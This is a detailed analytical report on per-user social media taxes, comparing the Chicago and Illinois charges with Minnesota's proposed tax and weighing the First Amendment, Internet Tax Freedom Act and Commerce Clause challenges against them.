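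Tax advisers disagree about how closely Illinois followed Chicago. KPMG's *Illinois budget contains variety of tax measures* (2026) calls the two charges similar, while EY's *Illinois budget includes new social media and digital taxes* (2026) finds that they differ "significantly". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the two charges count users in much the same way but have different legal forms and rates. Chicago's is legally an amusement tax, the same kind the city puts on concert tickets, while Illinois's is a fee with graduated rates. EY's concern was that a company can't assume guidance on one will apply to the other.

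Platforms will have to pay both the Illinois and Chicago taxes. The Illinois law stops cities from taxing targeted advertising but doesn't mention taxes on users, and Chicago is still budgeting for its own user tax in 2027. At the top rates, a platform will owe the city $12 a year for each Chicago user, plus the state's new 10% tax on targeted advertising. For Meta, that comes to about $35 per Facebook user in Chicago, or 15% of its revenue from that user. Pinterest, which earns much less from each user, would owe almost $15, or about half its revenue from that user. These are upper estimates because they treat all revenue as targeted advertising and ignore the lower tax bands.

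### How Illinois's fee compares with Minnesota's bill

Illinois governor JB Pritzker proposed the fee in February 2026. The legislature passed it on 1 June as part of a large revenue bill, SB 3019, and Pritzker signed it on 16 June. The fee's rates and fixed amounts, including the $165,000, match those in Minnesota's 2025 bill. New York's brackets were quite different, so Illinois probably took its numbers from Minnesota.

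| | Minnesota's bill | Illinois's law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Tax | Fee |
| Who administers it | Department of Revenue | Secretary of State |
| Monthly deadline | 20th | 14th |
| Monthly rates | 10, 25 and 50 cents | 10, 25 and 50 cents |
| Adjustment for inflation | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Expected revenue | About $100 million a year | About $200 million a year |

The Illinois Secretary of State's office, which mainly issues driver's licenses and registers companies, will run the fee. The state's revenue department will run the other new digital taxes in the same law, so platforms that sell ads will report to two offices with different deadlines. Lawmakers may have given the fee to the Secretary of State to make it look more like a license than a tax.

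*Illinois Governor Signs Budget, Imposing New Tax on Social Media Companies* (Cortright, 2026) reports that state officials expect $200 million from the fee. Minnesota's method would suggest a higher figure. Illinois has about 2.2 times as many people as Minnesota, and if each platform had 2.2 times as many users there, the same brackets would raise roughly $250 million to $275 million a year, because more of those users would fall in the top band. If the $200 million is a full-year figure, Illinois officials are being more cautious than Minnesota's, or Minnesota's estimate was too optimistic by about a quarter. Illinois's first payments should help settle this, and they will be better evidence than Chicago's because Illinois uses the same brackets as Minnesota's proposal.

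Advisers disagree about what platforms in Illinois's lowest bracket owe. In *Illinois legislature passes budget bill with new digital taxes* (2026), PwC applies the monthly fee of 10 cents per user only to users above 100,000, as Minnesota's bill does. EY and KPMG describe the fee as 10 cents for every user of a platform with between 100,000 and 500,000 users. Under EY and KPMG's reading, a platform with 100,000 users would owe nothing, but one with 100,001 would owe about $10,000 a month. The monthly fee would rise to $50,000 at 500,000 users, then drop to about $40,000 at 500,001.

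PwC's reading makes more sense. The $40,000 in the next bracket is exactly 10 cents on 400,000 users, and legislators probably wouldn't want the fee to fall as a platform grows. The other reading would cost a platform at most $120,000 a year, which is trivial for Meta but could matter to a small company just over the threshold.

From 2028, Illinois's fee is supposed to rise each year with consumer prices, which would avoid one weakness of Minnesota's bill. But PwC reports that the result is "rounded down to the nearest whole number". If that means whole cents, 3% inflation would raise the 50-cent rate to 51 cents and leave the other two unchanged. And if Illinois starts each year from the previous year's rounded rate, the 10-cent rate would rise only if inflation reached 10% in a single year. Illinois could avoid this by calculating each increase from the unrounded rate.

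The penalty for late payment is 100% of the unpaid fee for each month it remains unpaid. According to EY, it also applies to earlier penalties, so the debt would double every month. A platform that owed $1 million would then owe $64 million after six months. If the penalty applies only to the original fee, as PwC's summary suggests, the total would be $7 million. Either total is large enough that a platform unsure of its user count would be wise to pay the fee before disputing it.

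**Passing on the cost.** Pritzker's original plan would have barred platforms from passing the fee on to users. A narrower ban survived, which PwC says stops platforms from varying the price of access, features or in-app purchases by location to recover the fee. X therefore couldn't charge more for a subscription in Illinois than in Wisconsin to cover the fee, but it could raise the price slightly nationwide, and users in other states would then help pay it. The ban as PwC describes it covers charges to users, not advertisers, so Meta could probably add a surcharge for ads shown in Illinois, as it has in Europe.

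Illinois adopted the method of taxation that Walz proposed, but there's no sign that it did so for the same reason. EY, PwC and KPMG don't mention AI in their accounts of the fee.

### Would Minnesota have given credit for the Illinois fee?

A student from Illinois at the University of Minnesota might have an Instagram account with a mailing address in Naperville but connect every day from Minneapolis, so each state could presume that she was one of its users. Meta would then want to claim Minnesota's credit for another state's "identical" tax.

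The text favors the state. Illinois calls its charge a fee, defines a platform differently and, from 2028, will have different rates if the inflation adjustment works. Minnesota's revenue department could have cited any of these differences to refuse Meta the credit. Meta would still have had a reasonable argument in 2027, when the rates would have been the same. A credit for double taxation is of little use if any difference in wording defeats it, and a court might read "identical" as meaning a tax of the same kind on the same person.

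Claiming the credit for Chicago's tax would be even harder, because the credit was for taxes imposed by another state, not by a city.

The amounts would be small. A platform with 20,000 users whom both states counted would pay Minnesota at most $120,000 a year for them. The problem would grow if more states copied the design. A future Minnesota bill could fix it by replacing "identical" with "similar" and capping the credit, as Walz's proposed firearms tax did.

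### Taxes on advertising

News coverage often groups these per-user taxes with digital advertising taxes, which four states have enacted. Both kinds of tax affect many of the same companies, but per-user taxes depend on how many users a company has, while advertising taxes depend on its digital ad sales.

| Tax | Year enacted | What the amount depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, digital advertising | 2021 | Revenue from digital ads, at 2.5% to 10% depending on the company's worldwide revenue |
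| Washington, advertising services | 2025 | The price the advertiser pays, as with other sales taxes |
| Utah, targeted advertising | 2026 | Revenue from targeted digital ads |
| Illinois, targeted advertising | 2026 | Revenue from targeted ads, at 10% |
| Chicago, social media | 2025 | Number of users |
| Illinois, social media | 2026 | Number of users |

Illinois's advertising tax applies to companies with more than $1 million a year in receipts from targeted ads in the state. Unlike a social media fee, it covers search ads, so Google will pay it on its search business. It also covers targeted commercials on cable and satellite television. News organizations' own sites are exempt, the kind of exclusion Minnesota's broadcasters wanted spelled out in 2025.

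A per-user tax covers some services that an advertising tax misses. For example, a messaging app with millions of users and few ads could owe a lot under a per-user tax but almost nothing under an advertising tax.

Illinois is charging both a fee based on the number of users and a tax of 10% on targeted advertising revenue. The Illinois Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated that each would raise about $200 million, according to a news report quoted by TaxProf Blog, though the same report said the advertising tax's total revenue was unclear. Similar totals would be surprising, because Meta should owe far more under the advertising tax than under the fee. Either the fee will fall relatively heavily on other platforms or the advertising estimate is too low.

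The advertising taxes in Maryland, Washington and Utah all face legal challenges. Winslow (2026) reported in August, in *Utah sued over its new digital 'targeted advertising tax'*, that a taxpayers' association is challenging Utah's tax under federal law. Illinois legislators have left themselves time to change their plans. EY notes that they expected to work out more details before the taxes began and had already postponed another disputed law, on card payment fees, by a year.

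### Minnesota's DFL now has the votes

In November 2026 the DFL won both chambers of the Minnesota Legislature. Before recounts, it led by 20 seats in the House and 11 in the Senate, according to MPR News' *Minnesota Republicans hope for a seat at the table* (2026). Those leads give it 77 of 134 representatives and 39 of 67 senators, so it could still pass a tax if nine of its representatives and five of its senators, such as those from closely contested districts, voted no.

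The new leaders are also friendly to the idea. Stephenson, who supported the 2025 bill, is due to become Speaker. Samantha Sencer-Mura, the House majority whip, promised after the election to protect people from "the ills of big tech". MPR News' *Brighter Minnesota budget forecast projects $5.7B surplus* (2026) reported on 3 December that DFL leaders said they would like to raise taxes on social media companies and on people with the highest incomes.

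Klobuchar, who defeated Demuth for governor, is now the obstacle to the tax. Both candidates told a Chamber of Commerce audience in October that they would avoid new taxes, according to MPR News' *Minnesota governor hopefuls align against tax increases* (2026). Both also wanted more safeguards on AI. MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar has a long list of campaign promises* (2026) lists not raising taxes and trying to lower some among her commitments, and she has repeated since the election that tax increases are off the table.

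If Klobuchar vetoed a social media tax, overriding her would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 90 representatives and 45 senators. The DFL would need votes from 13 Republicans in the House and six in the Senate. Republicans support her promise, and Harry Niska, their new House leader, has said they will hold her to account if she raises costs. Niska also claims that DFL legislators campaigned on about $14 billion of new spending, which gives Republicans another reason to resist new revenue.

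DFL legislators could offer Klobuchar a trade in which a social media tax would pay for a larger cut in another tax. The Senate's 2026 plan to fund property tax refunds came close to this. She could then say that Minnesotans as a whole were paying less. But after ruling out new taxes without exceptions during her campaign, she would have to defend one that businesses expected to see in their advertising bills.

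### A surplus that partly depends on AI

The December forecast makes her promise easier to keep. In May, legislators expected to have almost nothing left at the end of FY 2028-29. They now expect $5.7 billion, and Niska wants to use some of it for property tax relief, a gas tax holiday and lower vehicle fees. A new $100 million tax is harder to argue for when the state expects to have that much left over.

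Supporters can answer that the good news is fragile because it depends heavily on the AI boom. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *SESSION DAILY* (2026) reports that the forecast describes corporate profits and capital gains as volatile sources of revenue. Wage and job growth in Minnesota remain low. In October, corporate tax receipts beat expectations, while income and sales taxes fell short. The federal government is still withholding hundreds of millions of dollars in Medicaid funding.

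The state is collecting more from profits while wages are growing slowly. This is the nearest thing to official support for Walz's claim that technology companies were making record profits while workers bore the costs. But the forecast doesn't link the slow wage growth to AI, and the state's payroll figures for the year to October were much more encouraging than its unemployment rate.

The $1.8 billion gap forecast for FY 2030-31 gives supporters a better argument. If revenue from Walz's tax kept growing at 3.8% a year, it would raise about $212 million over those two years, or 12% of the gap. An AI windfall may not close such a gap either. Marsden reports that California, which has had one, still faces deficits even though its revenue projections rose by $53 billion over three budget years.

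In 2027, unlike in 2026, legislators must pass a new two-year budget before July or parts of the government will shut down. DFL legislators could refuse to pass a budget without the tax, which would give them more leverage over Klobuchar than Walz had over Republicans. But voters would blame the DFL for shutting down a government that it controls, and $100 million a year is too little revenue to justify that risk.

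Minnesota is therefore unlikely to enact the tax in 2027 unless the economy worsens or the federal government makes much deeper cuts. Klobuchar has until mid-February to propose her budget, and the Legislature will probably spend the following three months revising it.

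## Is a per-user tax on social media lawful?

Walz's tax would probably have lost in court, although no court is known to have ruled on a tax that charges platforms by the user. The First Amendment was the greatest legal risk, because the US Supreme Court struck down a similarly structured Minnesota tax on newspapers in 1983. A federal law against discriminatory internet taxes was almost as great a risk, and the constitutional limits on taxing interstate business were a smaller one. The trade association NetChoice is making all three arguments against Chicago's tax, so Illinois judges may be the first to rule on them for a per-user tax.

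### Minnesota's tax on paper and ink

Minnesota used to exempt newspapers from its sales tax. In 1971 it began taxing the paper and ink that publishers used, and in 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. That left 11 publishers paying the tax. They put out 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers, and one of them, the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company, paid about two-thirds of the tax.

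In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue*, the Supreme Court faulted the state for creating a special tax for the press, and for an exemption that left only a few large newspapers paying it. Nobody had shown that legislators wanted to punish those newspapers, but the Court thought the power to tax a few publishers separately was dangerous because a government could threaten to raise the rate when it disliked their coverage. A government can't easily make that threat with a tax on everyone, because other businesses would object.

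A state can still defend a special tax on the press, but only if the tax serves a very important purpose that an ordinary tax wouldn't. Minnesota's purpose was to raise revenue, and the Court answered that the state could do that "by taxing businesses generally".

Walz's tax closely resembles Minnesota's old tax on paper and ink. It would fall on about 14 platforms, while the old tax fell on 11 publishers. Both have a threshold of 100,000, measured in users for the new tax and dollars for the old one. Meeks, who runs the Freedom Foundation of Minnesota, urged legislators not to fight "a case Minnesota has already lost". She said the 1983 ruling was about taxes based on audience size, which is slightly wrong, since that tax depended on paper and ink. Her description better fits *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), in which the Court struck down a Louisiana tax on advertising in newspapers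 that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Almost all of those newspapers opposed Huey Long, the state's dominant politician.

Minnesota also argued in 1983 that its tax on paper and ink replaced the sales tax that newspapers didn't pay, and might even cost them less. Supporters of Walz's tax would probably make a similar argument. The Court rejected this argument. It refused to compare the two burdens because it thought judges were badly placed to do so, and it asked why Minnesota hadn't just taxed newspaper sales. Supporters therefore couldn't win by showing that 50 cents a month is cheap.

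On the second point, the state has a better argument now. It could have charged sales tax on newspapers, but it can't do that with Facebook, which is free to use. If users give Facebook their data in exchange for the service, a per-user tax is a practical substitute for a sales tax. But that reasoning would justify a special tax on free services in general, and Walz's tax would leave out most of them.

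### When a state can treat media differently

Arkansas charged sales tax on general-interest magazines but exempted newspapers and religious, professional, trade and sports journals. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987) because officials had to look at a magazine's content to decide whether it owed tax.

In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Court let Arkansas charge sales tax on cable television while exempting newspapers and magazines. About 100 cable systems paid the tax, and the amount did not depend on what they showed. The Court held that a state may tax some media more than others as long as the tax isn't directed at particular ideas and doesn't threaten to suppress them.

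*Leathers* is the most helpful of these precedents for Minnesota, but it would not be enough by itself. The cable companies paid a tax that also applied to many other businesses, whereas only social media companies would have paid Walz's tax.

The other Arkansas case is a bigger problem for Chicago than for Minnesota. Chicago exempts any "bona fide news" website from its tax, and NetChoice argues that the city therefore chooses taxpayers by the content they publish. Minnesota's definition mostly distinguishes services by what they do, such as email or search, so a judge would be less likely to find that it favors particular subjects.

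### Speakers or data collectors?

Minnesota could argue that the newspaper cases don't protect Facebook, because it mostly shows people what other users wrote, while newspapers write most of what they print. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which reviewed Florida and Texas laws restricting how platforms moderate content, makes this argument much harder. The Supreme Court explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, much as an editor does. It sent both states' cases back to lower courts without deciding how far this protection extends to other services, such as direct messages.

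The state's best reply is that Walz's tax doesn't depend on how a platform edits content. A platform would owe the same whether it removed every offensive post or none, and WhatsApp would probably owe tax even though it mostly carries private messages. On this view, Minnesota would be taxing the business practice of collecting data, and the companies that do it happen to publish speech.

Comparing YouTube with Netflix shows the weakness of this reply. Both record what their Minnesota users watch and use the data to recommend videos. Only YouTube would owe the tax, because its users make most of its videos. The two companies differ in what they publish, not in whether they collect data. Banks, airlines and supermarkets also hold data on more than 100,000 Minnesotans but would pay nothing.

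Even if a court agreed that the tax singles out speakers, it might not apply the strictest test. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices accepted that TikTok's size, the data it collected and its exposure to a foreign adversary's control justified treating it differently from other platforms. Minnesota could argue that social media companies' large-scale data collection similarly justifies taxing them differently.

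But the federal government wanted to stop China from getting Americans' data, and the law was a direct way of doing that. Minnesota would have to name a purpose that its tax serves comparably well. It couldn't rely on privacy, because a platform that collected less data on each user would owe the same tax. Revenue was not a good enough reason in 1983. Preparing workers for AI is an important goal, but it doesn't explain why social media companies in particular should pay, which makes the weak connection between the tax and AI job losses a legal problem as well as a political one.

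NetChoice has its own difficulty because it is challenging Chicago's whole tax, not only the tax's effect on one company. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said that this kind of First Amendment challenge must address the full range of services a law covers. Masnick and Gellis (2026) report in *ccia*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, that the Florida case is still going to trial, five years after a judge first found the law unconstitutional. A court could also ask which of the taxed platforms select posts for users and which mainly carry messages. A company with a curated feed, such as Pinterest, might win faster by challenging its own tax bill.

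NetChoice has also lost some legal support for its case since March. Its Chicago complaint repeatedly cites a ruling against an Ohio law that restricted minors' use of social media. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its social media law, according to Masnick and Gellis (2026), in *netchoice*, another Techdirt collection. That case was about protecting children, not taxes, so it doesn't weaken the newspaper precedents. But the ruling suggests judges may be more willing than before to let states treat social media as a special case.

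### What is the offline version of Facebook?

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016, bars states and cities from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. Congress meant to stop them from taxing something sold online but not the same thing sold in a shop.

The Act's definition of electronic commerce includes delivering services or information over the internet "whether or not for consideration" (payment), so Minnesota couldn't avoid the Act by arguing that Instagram is free. A tax on such a service is discriminatory if the state doesn't generally impose it on similar services "accomplished through other means", and the dispute would be over which services count as similar.

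| Offline comparison | What it has in common with Facebook | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A free newspaper with a letters page | Publishes readers' writing and earns money from ads | Knows little about each reader |
| A community noticeboard or social club | Lets people post news and meet one another | Usually sells no targeted ads |
| A hardware store's loyalty card | Gives people something in return for data about them | Doesn't host their conversations |

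Meeks prefers to compare platforms with newspapers and notes that local papers also host community forums. NetChoice (2026) compared platforms with "offline social venues" in *NetChoice Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker*. Neither newspapers nor offline venues would have owed Walz's tax, so Minnesota would very likely lose if a court accepted either comparison.

The state would do better to argue that no offline service is similar. Social media platforms rank vast numbers of posts for each user, which noticeboards and newspapers don't do. If there is no similar offline service, the state can't be treating one more favorably.

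NetChoice reads the Act the opposite way. Its complaint quotes a 1998 House committee report in which Christopher Cox, one of the law's sponsors, said that services with "no comparable off-line equivalent" would be protected from taxation. His examples included "Internet bulletin boards", an early form of social media. This is good evidence of what Cox intended, but a committee report isn't law, and a judge might find that the text requires an actual offline equivalent for comparison.

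Minnesota's best answers to the two federal objections would also be hard to use together. To answer the First Amendment objection, the state would want to say that it was taxing data collection, an ordinary business practice. But many offline businesses collect data too, such as hardware stores with loyalty cards, and challengers could use them as a very good comparison under the Internet Tax Freedom Act. The state would then want to say that social media is unlike anything else, which would come close to admitting that it had singled out one medium for a special tax.

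Kim and Shanske's argument that users exchange their data for free services partly supports the tax. A defender could add that a hardware store already collects sales tax when a customer uses a loyalty card, so a tax on platforms would only make the treatment equal. That is a fair economic argument, but the test under the Act is whether the state generally imposes the tax on similar transactions, and Minnesota has no per-person tax on loyalty cards.

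Illinois's highest court took a strict view in *Performance Marketing Association v. Hamer* (2013), striking down a law that made retailers collect tax if they used certain kinds of online marketing but not if they used comparable offline marketing. Cook County judges have to follow that decision, but Minnesota's courts don't. Marketing was also an easier case because everyone could identify the offline version.

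### Does it help to call the tax a fee?

The Act doesn't cover a fee for a specific privilege, service or benefit. Pritzker's office has insisted on calling Illinois's charge a "platform fee", according to longform.social. Paul Taske, who directs NetChoice's litigation, says the charge "is structured as a tax" and that legislators discussed it as one (Talamonti, 2026, *Illinois sued over digital tax, fee*).

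Taske probably has the better argument. A company that buys a fishing license gets permission to fish, and one that pays a toll gets to use the road, but it's unclear what a platform gets from Illinois for 50 cents per user. Supporters say the charge makes companies pay for the damage social media does to society (Bilyk, 2026, *Illinois ‘social media tax’ unconstitutional, illegal, lawsuit says*). Compensating the public may be a good reason to charge a company, but it doesn't give the company anything in return.

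Minnesota couldn't have used this defense, because Walz's bill called the charge a tax and the money would have gone to programs for workers and other businesses.

### Taxing interstate business

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long read it as limiting state taxes on that trade. Under *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), a tax must meet four conditions:

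1. The activity has a substantial connection with the state.
2. The state taxes only its fair share of the activity.
3. The tax doesn't discriminate against interstate commerce.
4. The tax is fairly related to what the state provides.

Walz's tax would easily meet the first requirement. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court let a state require online retailers to collect sales tax even if they had no building or employees there, as long as they did enough business with its residents. A platform with more than 100,000 Minnesota accounts does a lot of business in the state.

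The third condition shouldn't be a serious problem either. Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation told Talamonti that Illinois's charges discriminate against interstate commerce by overtaxing activity in other states. Walz's tax wouldn't be discriminatory just because almost every company paying it is based outside Minnesota. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a law that fell entirely on out-of-state oil companies, since Maryland had no oil refiners of its own to favor. A Minnesota platform with as many local users as Snapchat would owe the same tax.

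Under the fourth, courts don't require a state to spend a tax's revenue on the companies that pay it. In *Commonwealth Edison v. Montana* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a coal tax of up to 30% without asking whether it matched what mining cost the state. Minnesota could therefore tax platforms and spend the money on retraining bookkeepers.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Courts test it by imagining that every state had adopted the same tax. The tax fails if a business operating in several states would then pay more than a business operating in only one. NetChoice's example is a student from New York who attends a university in Chicago. Both places could count the student as a resident, so a platform could pay twice for one person, and Chicago gives no credit for taxes paid elsewhere.

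Walz's bill does have a credit for another state's "identical" tax on the same consumer. Few taxpayers could claim it in practice, because another state's tax is unlikely to be identical. But under this test, courts assume that every state has an identical tax, so the credit would always apply. The drafters may well have chosen the word for that reason. The credit gives Minnesota a much better defense than Chicago has, although a court might still object that the bill doesn't explain how to calculate it.

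The same word causes a problem under the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which also bans multiple taxes on the same electronic commerce. That ban applies even when two states' taxes have different rates or work differently, unless there is a credit for tax paid to the other state. If Illinois and Minnesota both charged a platform for the student from Naperville, and Minnesota refused a credit because the two charges weren't identical, the platform would have a strong claim for that student's share of the tax. The problem would be easy to fix and probably wouldn't invalidate the whole tax.

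Wethekam and Nicely, who wrote for the business group COST about the 2025 bill, raised a different objection, that treating all data as equally valuable causes problems under both the Commerce Clause and the Due Process Clause, which requires a reasonable connection between a tax and what a company does in the state. This argument seems legally weak. States charge the same tax on a gallon of cheap gasoline as on a gallon of premium. The Supreme Court has struck down flat truck taxes that didn't vary with how far a truck drove in the state, but a platform's bill would rise with its number of Minnesota users.

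### The lawsuits in Illinois

NetChoice sued Chicago on 13 March 2026 in the Circuit Court of Cook County, asking the court to declare the city's tax unlawful and stop its collection. Besides the three federal objections, it argued that Illinois's constitution bars cities from taxing an occupation without the legislature's permission. Chicago calls its charge a tax on amusement, and NetChoice replied that people also use social media to look for jobs and follow breaking news. A ruling that Chicago needed the legislature's permission could defeat its tax without deciding whether a state can impose one, because a state doesn't need that permission.

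City officials have said little about how they will defend the tax. The law department told WTTW News that it rests on "strong legal footing" (*Tech Group Sues Chicago Over First in the Nation Social Media Tax*). In Reed's *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan* (2026), a city lawyer said in June that the case was still at an early stage, and the mayor's policy chief said officials had kept the legal limits in mind while drafting the tax. Chicago is also preparing for a possible defeat. WTTW News reported in September that the city had collected the tax but set the money aside.

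A legal analysis quoted in Capitol Fax's *Big Tech sues over Chicago social media tax* (2026) predicted that the Chicago tax would be a test case for other governments and advised Illinois to be conservative about its own revenue until that tax survived in court. Illinois still went ahead with a per-user fee and a tax on targeted advertising. On 11 September NetChoice filed two more suits in the same court, one against each measure. Both suits rely on the First Amendment and the Internet Tax Freedom Act.

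Pritzker seems to have more confidence in the fee than in the advertising tax. The budget included revenue from the fee. According to Reed, Pritzker told reporters in June that the state hadn't counted on revenue from the advertising tax because officials were "a little unsure" what would come of it.

No ruling or injunction had been reported in any of the three cases by early December 2026. Unless a judge blocks the Illinois fee before 1 January 2027, platforms will begin to owe it while the case continues. Judges are often reluctant to block a tax when a later refund would undo the harm, so the lack of an injunction would be weak evidence of who will win.

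NetChoice's letter to Pritzker also claimed that Minnesota had dropped its tax after "recognizing the legal risks". The legal objections were public, but Republican opposition in the tied House is a better explanation.

### What Maryland's cases have settled

The most relevant rulings so far concern Maryland's tax on digital advertising. A county judge struck it down in October 2022 under the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the Commerce Clause and the First Amendment, according to VATupdate's *Digital advertising tax struck down* (2022). The state's highest court then reversed that decision without ruling on whether the tax was constitutional, because the companies challenging the tax should have gone to the Maryland Tax Court first, according to AppleMagazine's *Maryland Supreme Court Reverses Ruling on Digital Ad Tax*.

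The Tax Court ruled on the main questions on 14 August 2026, siding with Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock in three separate cases and ordering the state to refund their 2022 taxes with interest. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the court found that digital advertising was similar to traditional advertising, so taxing only the digital kind was discriminatory. KPMG's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising services tax is unconstitutional* (2026) reports that Maryland's tax collector had asked for a hearing on that question, but the court decided the cases without a trial.

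This counts against Illinois's advertising tax, but less clearly against a per-user tax. A banner ad and a billboard both promote a product to people who see them, but TikTok has no obvious offline equivalent.

The Commerce Clause part of the ruling should be even less of a problem for Minnesota. Maryland's rates ranged from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue, so two companies that each sold $10 million of digital ads in Maryland could owe $250,000 and $1 million because they did different amounts of business elsewhere. That was partly why the tax failed, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Under Walz's bill, only the number of Minnesota users affected the rate.

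One of the three decisions also found that Maryland's exemption for broadcast news media violated the First Amendment, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026). Minnesota's broadcasters asked legislators in 2025 to keep the social media tax from covering them. A special exemption for news companies would have given platforms another legal argument against the tax.

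The Maryland decisions don't bind other states, and they may be overturned. The Tax Court is formally an administrative agency, and its decisions can be appealed to the ordinary courts. The companies' opponents had until 13 September to appeal, according to Lookuptax (2026). AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026) reports that the leaders of Maryland's legislature said they disagreed with the ruling and expected the case to continue.

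In August, Washington State was facing a similar challenge to its sales tax on advertising services, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026). No decision in that case had been reported. Washington's tax is part of its general sales tax, which should help it under the First Amendment. But it leaves out newspaper, broadcast and billboard advertising, so it faces the same comparison between taxed and untaxed advertising on which Maryland lost.

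### Can a state stop companies from passing on the tax?

Maryland also barred companies from adding its tax to a customer's bill as a "separate fee, surcharge, or line-item", though they could raise their advertising prices to cover it. A federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled in August 2025 that the ban violated the First Amendment. Judge Richardson (2025), in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Brooke Lierman*, wrote that companies could pass on the cost only "in silence", which kept customers from learning why they were paying more and protected the state from blame. The court sent the case back to a lower court to decide on a remedy, according to PwC's *Fourth Circuit finds Maryland’s pass‑through prohibition in digital advertising tax unconstitutional* (2025).

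The ruling leaves room for a law that limits the price itself. Illinois forbids platforms from raising prices or adding charges to make Illinois users pay the fee, according to Beecher Local's *‘Half-baked’ Illinois social media tax poised to tee up court challenges* (2026). That looks more like ordinary price regulation than Maryland's rule, which let companies charge more as long as they didn't itemize the tax. A court could still object if Illinois used its rule to punish a platform for telling users about the fee.

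Platforms would have had to challenge Walz's tax in Minnesota's own courts and then ask the US Supreme Court to hear the case, as the newspaper did in 1983. The Tax Injunction Act generally keeps challenges to state taxes out of federal trial courts. In the Fourth Circuit case, federal judges dismissed the challenges to Maryland's tax itself for that reason and heard only the dispute over what companies could tell customers.

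### What would decide a Minnesota case

The First Amendment objection is the strongest because it requires the fewest new legal steps. If platforms with curated feeds count as the press for tax purposes, the 1983 case nearly decides the matter. A court might still strike the tax down under the Internet Tax Freedom Act instead, since judges usually prefer to rely on a statute when that avoids a constitutional question.

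Minnesota legislators would learn the most if the Cook County court ruled on whether a charge based on data collection singles out speakers, and on whether an online service with no obvious offline equivalent can be discriminated against. If NetChoice won only because Chicago exceeded a city's powers or exempted news sites, the ruling would have little effect on Minnesota's version. A US Supreme Court decision would settle more but could take years.

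Legislators could also improve the tax's chances in court by applying it to every large business that collects data on Minnesotans, online or offline. This would be closer to the New York bill from which Minnesota's tax derives. The broader tax would look more like the general one in *Leathers*, and it would remove the easiest examples of untaxed offline competitors. It would also apply to banks, retailers and airlines, whose opposition might be harder to overcome than the platforms'.

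Passing the narrow version and waiting for a ruling would be risky for the budget. Walz's tax was expected to raise $244.5 million by the end of FY 2029. Maryland's first refund orders came more than four years after the start of the tax year they covered. If Minnesota's case had taken as long, the AI readiness council could have given most of the money to employers and training providers before a court ordered the state to refund it. Chicago's approach of holding the money until the case ends would avoid that, but laid-off workers would have to wait for help.
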